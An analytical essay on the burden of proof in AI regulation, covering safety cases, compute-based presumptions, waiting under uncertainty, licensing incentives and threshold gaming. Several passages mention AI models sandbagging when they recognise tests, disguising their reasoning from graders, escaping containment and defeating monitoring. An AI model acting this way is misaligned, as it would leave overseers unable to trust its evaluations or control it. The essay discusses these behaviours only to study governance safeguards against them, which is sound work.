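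The International Court of Justice refused to shift the burden in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Uruguay had authorised a large pulp mill on a river it shares with Argentina. Argentina argued that the treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill would not cause significant environmental damage. The court held that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the treaty, but that this did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina therefore had to prove the damage it alleged, and it failed to do so.

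Uruguay didn't have to prove the mill harmless, but the court expected it to cooperate by providing evidence it held. The court found that Uruguay had broken the treaty by failing to notify the commission that manages the river before authorising the mill. It also held that international law requires a country to assess the environmental impact of a project that may do significant harm across a border.

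The judges could leave the burden on Argentina partly because the mill had been running for over two years, and they could examine measurements of what it released into the river. No court could wait for similar measurements of an extinction. But the judgment shows that a general commitment to precaution may not be enough to reverse the burden of proof between countries. Planners who want an AI treaty to make developers prove safety should write that requirement into the text.

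### Safety cases

A safety case is the most direct way to put the burden of proof on a developer. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from healthcare to high-rise building now use them.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a set of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a company might claim that its model can't help an amateur attack a power grid, and offer as evidence that the model failed a series of hacking tests. The argument has to explain why a model that could help would have passed those tests. It has to rule out other reasons for the failure, such as that the testers gave the model poor tools, or that it recognised the tests and failed on purpose. Feakins and colleagues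 complain that one published framework leaves out this step and uses evidence alone to support a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

OpenAI moved towards safety cases after the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, until it had "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier.

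The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several OpenAI guidelines that would make the evidence more reliable. Developers would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set the levels of this awareness that would block further progress. They would keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. They would also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise its reasoning. These are sensible responses to the danger that a model will interfere with its own safety test.

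A smaller rule from August puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue an activity. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That burden is reasonable here because a pause of a few hours does little harm and is easy to reverse, while an escaped agent may do harm and be hard to recapture.

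OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new abilities emerging at each level of capability make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Lee and colleagues explain that aircraft engineers build to a precise specification and can list the ways each part might fail, whereas AI developers train a model first and discover what it can do afterwards. Developers often have no correct answers to test the model against, so they argue that it is no worse than some existing system. They can't make that argument for superintelligence, because no comparable system exists.

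Researchers can't yet write a full safety case for systems far more advanced than today's. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have written what they call sketches and templates, which help identify missing evidence. But a sketch with large gaps shouldn't be enough to license a system that could kill everyone.

A complete safety case can still be worthless. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case that contractors had finished the year before had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". Feakins and colleagues call this kind of exercise "paper safety" and worry that AI companies could repeat it. Most AI safety cases so far concentrate on release, when the developer reports that it looked for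 dangerous behaviour and found none. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the tests only confirm that it is safe.

### A presumption above a trigger

A regulator could also presume that certain models are dangerous and let their developers argue otherwise. The European Union's AI Act does something similar but milder. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places it among models with systemic risk. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the category if the Commission finds the argument inadequate.

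A company that fails to rebut the presumption can keep training, but it has to evaluate its model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A crude trigger is acceptable when the consequences are this mild, and would be much harder to justify for a ban. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, even if a company showed that its model was harmless.

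The trigger also becomes outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that at first needed 10^25 operations would need about 4 × 10^23 three years later and would no longer trigger the presumption. The Commission can change the figure, but someone must first notice that it is outdated.

Superintelligence presents a further gap because it could be dangerous before anyone releases it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models covered by European and Californian law. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. A presumption meant to prevent catastrophe would also have to apply before a dangerous training run.

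### Waiting and monitoring

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, identifies when regulators should wait and monitor a technology rather than immediately permit or prohibit it. The innovation principle, promoted by European industry, is a rule that officials should fully assess how a regulation would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that modest versions of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible, because both require officials to count the harm from wrongly forbidding a technology as well as from wrongly allowing it.

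In Kaivanto's model, the decision depends on the ratio between the expected losses from these two mistakes. The regulator should forbid the technology if wrongly forbidding it has a much lower expected loss than wrongly allowing it, allow it if the expected loss is much higher, and wait for more evidence in between. The width of this middle range depends on how well the available science can distinguish dangerous technologies from safe ones.

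A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether a system is safe or dangerous. A worrying result is then four times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, and the reverse is true of a reassuring result. The test can change the decision only if the cost ratio is between 1/4 and 4.

| Accuracy of the test | Forbid whatever it shows | Wait for the result | Allow whatever it shows |
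|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | Ratio below 1 | Never | Ratio above 1 |
| 80% | Ratio below 1/4 | 1/4 to 4 | Ratio above 4 |
| 95% | Ratio below 1/19 | 1/19 to 19 | Ratio above 19 |

Now suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and wrongly allowing it would be 100 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it. The ratio is 0.9 × 1 divided by 0.1 × 100, or 0.09. With the 80% test, the regulator should forbid the system whatever the result, because even a reassuring result would leave a 2.7% risk, and the error-cost rule allows only about 1%. With the 95% test, a reassuring result would reduce the risk to 0.6%, so the result is worth waiting for. A company that wants permission to train a risky system therefore has a strong reason to pay for better tests.

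People who don't trust the testers are in the first row of the table, however good the tests are. Kaivanto expects them to split into groups that each follow their own view of the costs, with no middle range in which they would agree to wait. This seems to describe what could happen if the public came to believe that AI companies write their own test results.

Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a technology for a limited time and on a limited scale while a regulator watches. The limits are supposed to bring the cost ratio into the middle range. But the ratio wouldn't change if a smaller trial reduced the harm and the benefits in the same proportion. A sandbox helps when it prevents most of the harm and keeps most of what people would learn. A trial of a medical chatbot in one hospital could do this, because doctors there could notice its mistakes before thousands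 of other hospitals bought it. A trial of superintelligence might not, since even a small one could cause all of the harm.

### Making companies prove compliance

Shifting the burden of proof is difficult when the company knows far more about its model than the regulator, who can only observe the model's behaviour in a limited number of tests. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out when a regulator can overcome this difficulty.

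Their solution is to make companies bet on their own compliance. Suppose a licence costs 10 and is worth 20 to a company if its model passes a test. If a compliant model passes 80% of the time, its maker can expect a return of 16 and should apply. If a non-compliant model passes only 40% of the time, its maker can expect 8 and should not. The regulator doesn't need to know which models comply, because companies with non-compliant models have a reason not to apply.

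Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can exclude every non-compliant company and keep every compliant one only if a random mixture of non-compliant models is always non-compliant too. A technical condition about models exactly on the boundary also applies. Many reasonable rules fail the mixture requirement, such as a rule that a medical model must be right more than 65% of the time for men and for women. If one model is right 90% of the time for men and 50% for women, and a second has the opposite results, both break the rule. But a company that chose between them at random for each patient would be right 70% of the time for both groups, and would pass without improving either model.

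If the regulator refused a licence to anyone whose results might come from such a mixture, it would also refuse an honest company with a single model that was right 70% of the time for everyone. A rule about average accuracy avoids this problem, because mixing two models that are below the required average always produces a result below it. Long checklists often have the problem even when each item would work well alone, so a licence with 20 separate safety requirements may be easier to game than it looks.

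The scheme relies on companies staying out of the market when they expect to lose money, but a company that believed it was about to build superintelligence might pay almost any fee. The tests must also resemble real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its results won't predict how it behaves in use. Singh and colleagues' result is useful for faults that regulators can measure repeatedly, such as biased medical advice, but it doesn't show how to make a company prove that its system won't cause human extinction.

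### Promises without a default

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

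The accord therefore doesn't impose a burden of proof in the full sense, because a company that fails to satisfy its auditor doesn't lose by default. It may still be valuable if auditors find things companies would have missed or kept quiet, and a later law could attach consequences to those findings.

OpenAI has itself asked for mandatory national requirements, and for governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". It has also called for international standards that would give countries "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. These definitions would amount to a common standard of proof, which would be an improvement because two companies that each promise strong evidence of safety can currently mean quite different things.

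### Three proposals

A variable burden gives different answers for a reporting duty, a licence for frontier training and an indefinite worldwide ban.

| Proposal | What could go badly wrong | What planners must show | What decentralists or developers must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Wasted work and leaked secrets | The danger is plausible and the reports would help officials to see it | To avoid the duty, that it would do serious harm which confidentiality can't prevent |
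| Licence for frontier training | Delayed benefits, and established companies using the rules against rivals | Serious harm is plausible above the trigger, and lighter rules would not be enough | To get a licence, that this training run is acceptably safe |
| Indefinite worldwide ban | War, lasting surveillance, and the permanent loss of large benefits | The danger is substantial, the ban would reduce it, nothing less would do, and enforcement would not cause a comparable disaster | To train superintelligence instead, that someone can keep control of it and that nobody will use it to seize power |

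Planners can already meet the burden for a reporting duty, because the duty does little harm, a legislature can repeal it, and both sides need the information. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how reporting could work inside a single AI project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether such a project is a good idea. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time computation increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for halting development. This matches a variable burden, under which a report needs much less justification than a halt.

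The interval between reports matters. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations each time effective computation doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A 100-fold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of evaluations under OpenAI's rule but only two under Google DeepMind's.

The burden for a licence is heavier, but planners could reduce it by matching the default to the risk. American drug law has two defaults. A company that has applied to test a new drug on people may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. An AI regulator could use the first default for a model slightly larger than existing ones, so that its delays would not hold up ordinary work, and the second for a system that might escape control.

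Some developers already accept the second default for the most dangerous step. Business Today quotes OpenAI as writing that companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human direction, "unless and until it can be done safely". It would be hard to call a legal burden outrageous when the leading company says it should meet the same one voluntarily, even though a decentralist could reasonably reply that OpenAI was speaking about its own industry's conduct and can change its mind.

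A licence whose standard nobody can meet, like Tegmark's for superintelligence, is in effect a ban, so planners have to meet the heavier burden of justifying a ban.

Planners haven't met the burden for an indefinite worldwide ban. They can show that the danger is plausible and perhaps substantial, but they can't yet show that inspectors could find hidden training or that enforcement would stay peaceful. Decentralists haven't met their burden for training superintelligence either. They would have to show how a company would keep control of a system more capable than its staff, and what would stop the company from using that system to escape the law.

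### Scope, expiry dates and review

Planners can lower their burden of proof by proposing more limited rules. A narrow rule leaves more useful work unrestricted, a temporary one does less damage if it is mistaken, and a scheduled review gives people a chance to correct it. But these limits may also make the rule less effective, which raises the burden again.

Suppose extinction is a loss of 100, and an indefinite ban has an expected loss of 10 from war, surveillance and lost benefits. If the ban removes half of the extinction risk, it is worthwhile when that risk is above 20%. A two-year halt on the largest training runs might have an expected loss of only 0.5. If the halt removes a twentieth of the risk, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%, so its supporters need less evidence of danger. If it removes only a hundredth, the risk has to be above 50%. So planners who propose a short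 halt still have to explain what governments or researchers would achieve during it.

Expiry dates lower the burden only if the rules do expire. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, although by law it lapses unless renewed. But some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. The difference is that a president can renew an emergency alone with a short notice, while Congress had to pass a new law. An AI halt that needed a fresh vote to continue would deserve a lighter initial burden of proof than one that an agency could extend by itself.

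A review has to be able to change the outcome, so it should come after a planned effort to gather evidence, and the people conducting it should be free to end the rule. Its terms should also state who bears the burden of proof at that point, which More's principle leaves unclear. Under a variable burden, the evidence planners need to renew the rule would depend on what has changed. They should need less if governments have established that inspections work without much surveillance, and more if the halt has already driven training into secret military projects.

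Developers can lower their burden in a similar way. A company that trains a model on isolated computers, protects its weights and agrees in advance on the signs that would make it stop is proposing something easier to undo than publishing the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the barriers hold. If outsiders could confirm that these measures work, they should count somewhat in OpenAI's favour when it applies for a licence.

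### Whether anyone can prove safety

For most AI systems, the burden is to show that the risk is acceptable, so Ball's objection that nobody can prove a negative misunderstands it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, and Preston rejected a zero-risk standard in the Telstra case. Developers can often provide evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

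The acceptable rate is much lower for catastrophic failures. Showing a rate below one in a million this way would take about 3 million trials without a failure, all resembling real use. A system that recognised the trials could pass every one and still be dangerous. Developers of very capable systems would therefore also have to argue that their containment and monitoring would work even if the system tried to defeat them. Nobody knows how to make that argument convincingly for superintelligence.

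So Ball's objection is partly right about superintelligence, where developers can't meet the burden for now. That alone doesn't make the burden unfair, since being unable to find out whether a ladder is safe doesn't give a handyman the right to send someone else up it. But planners still have to consider what people would lose by waiting.

### Gaming the thresholds

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. They can improve a model in ways the threshold doesn't measure, or combine several models, as in Singh and colleagues' example.

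In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence. As a common measure they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But the Greek technology site InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and don't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the limit. The scores OpenAI published also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

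Several different triggers are harder to avoid than one. A company might keep its computation low and its perplexity modest, but it would struggle to hide that its model can now do a month of research unaided, especially from evaluators who work inside the company. Regulators can also set a low trigger for reports and keep the reports simple. Companies would have little reason to work hard to avoid a short report, and the reports would show regulators who is approaching a more serious threshold. Some gaming would remain, and it would matter most for a ban, where a single undetected run could defeat the purpose. A planner who relies on a threshold for a ban should show how much evasion the ban could withstand.

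### The power of the judge

Decentralists worry that whoever decides whether a company has met its burden will gain too much power, but someone has to judge the evidence under any arrangement. At present, the company usually does. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI may judge honestly, but it is judging evidence about its own product while competitors try to overtake it.

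A planned industry standards body would help only partly. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027. The body would make it harder for one company to use lax standards. It could also let the three companies write rules that suit them and burden smaller rivals, which is the kind of capture Ball fears from a government regulator.

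Dividing the work would limit the power of any one party. Lee and colleagues describe a system in which developers build safety cases, government bodies or accredited outsiders check them, and a separate registry keeps the approved versions so that auditors can compare them later. A regulator that had to publish its reasons and name the missing evidence would find it harder to punish a company for its politics. Its remit should also be narrow. Ball expects a narrow remit to grow, so planners could require a new law for any extension.

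A central AI project makes this problem worse, because the government would be both the developer and the judge. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to block new training, a team that measures risks separately from the people who manage them, and safety cases at every checkpoint. These are good ideas, but the board would also be part of the project's leadership. Planners who favour a single project would need a judge outside it, perhaps including other governments, and would have to show that this judge could stop the project against the president's wishes.

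### Two grave harms

The most difficult objection is that the rule may give no answer when it matters most. If unrestricted development might end in extinction and a worldwide ban might end in nuclear war or permanent tyranny, both sides face a very heavy burden of proof that neither can meet.

Sometimes the two harms only appear to cancel out, because both pass the plausibility threshold although one is much more likely.

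Even if two policies really are tied, a third may be better. Suppose that unrestricted development carries a 10% risk of extinction. A ban backed by military threats would reduce this to 2% but add an 8% risk of an equally bad catastrophe, so the total would still be 10%. A treaty that relied on inspections and sanctions might reduce the risk of extinction only to 6%, but add just a 1% risk of such a catastrophe, for a total of 7%. Its supporters would have less to prove than supporters of the military ban, because the treaty would be less likely to cause a catastrophe and easier to leave. The rule would favour the treaty, even though it gives no reason to prefer either of the other two policies over the other.

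A good compromise may not always exist. If rivals ignored a treaty that had no military threats behind it, governments might have to choose between the original two policies. The rule would then give no guidance except to keep looking for evidence, and governments would have to decide on other grounds, such as whether it is worse to impose a danger on people or to fail to protect them from one.
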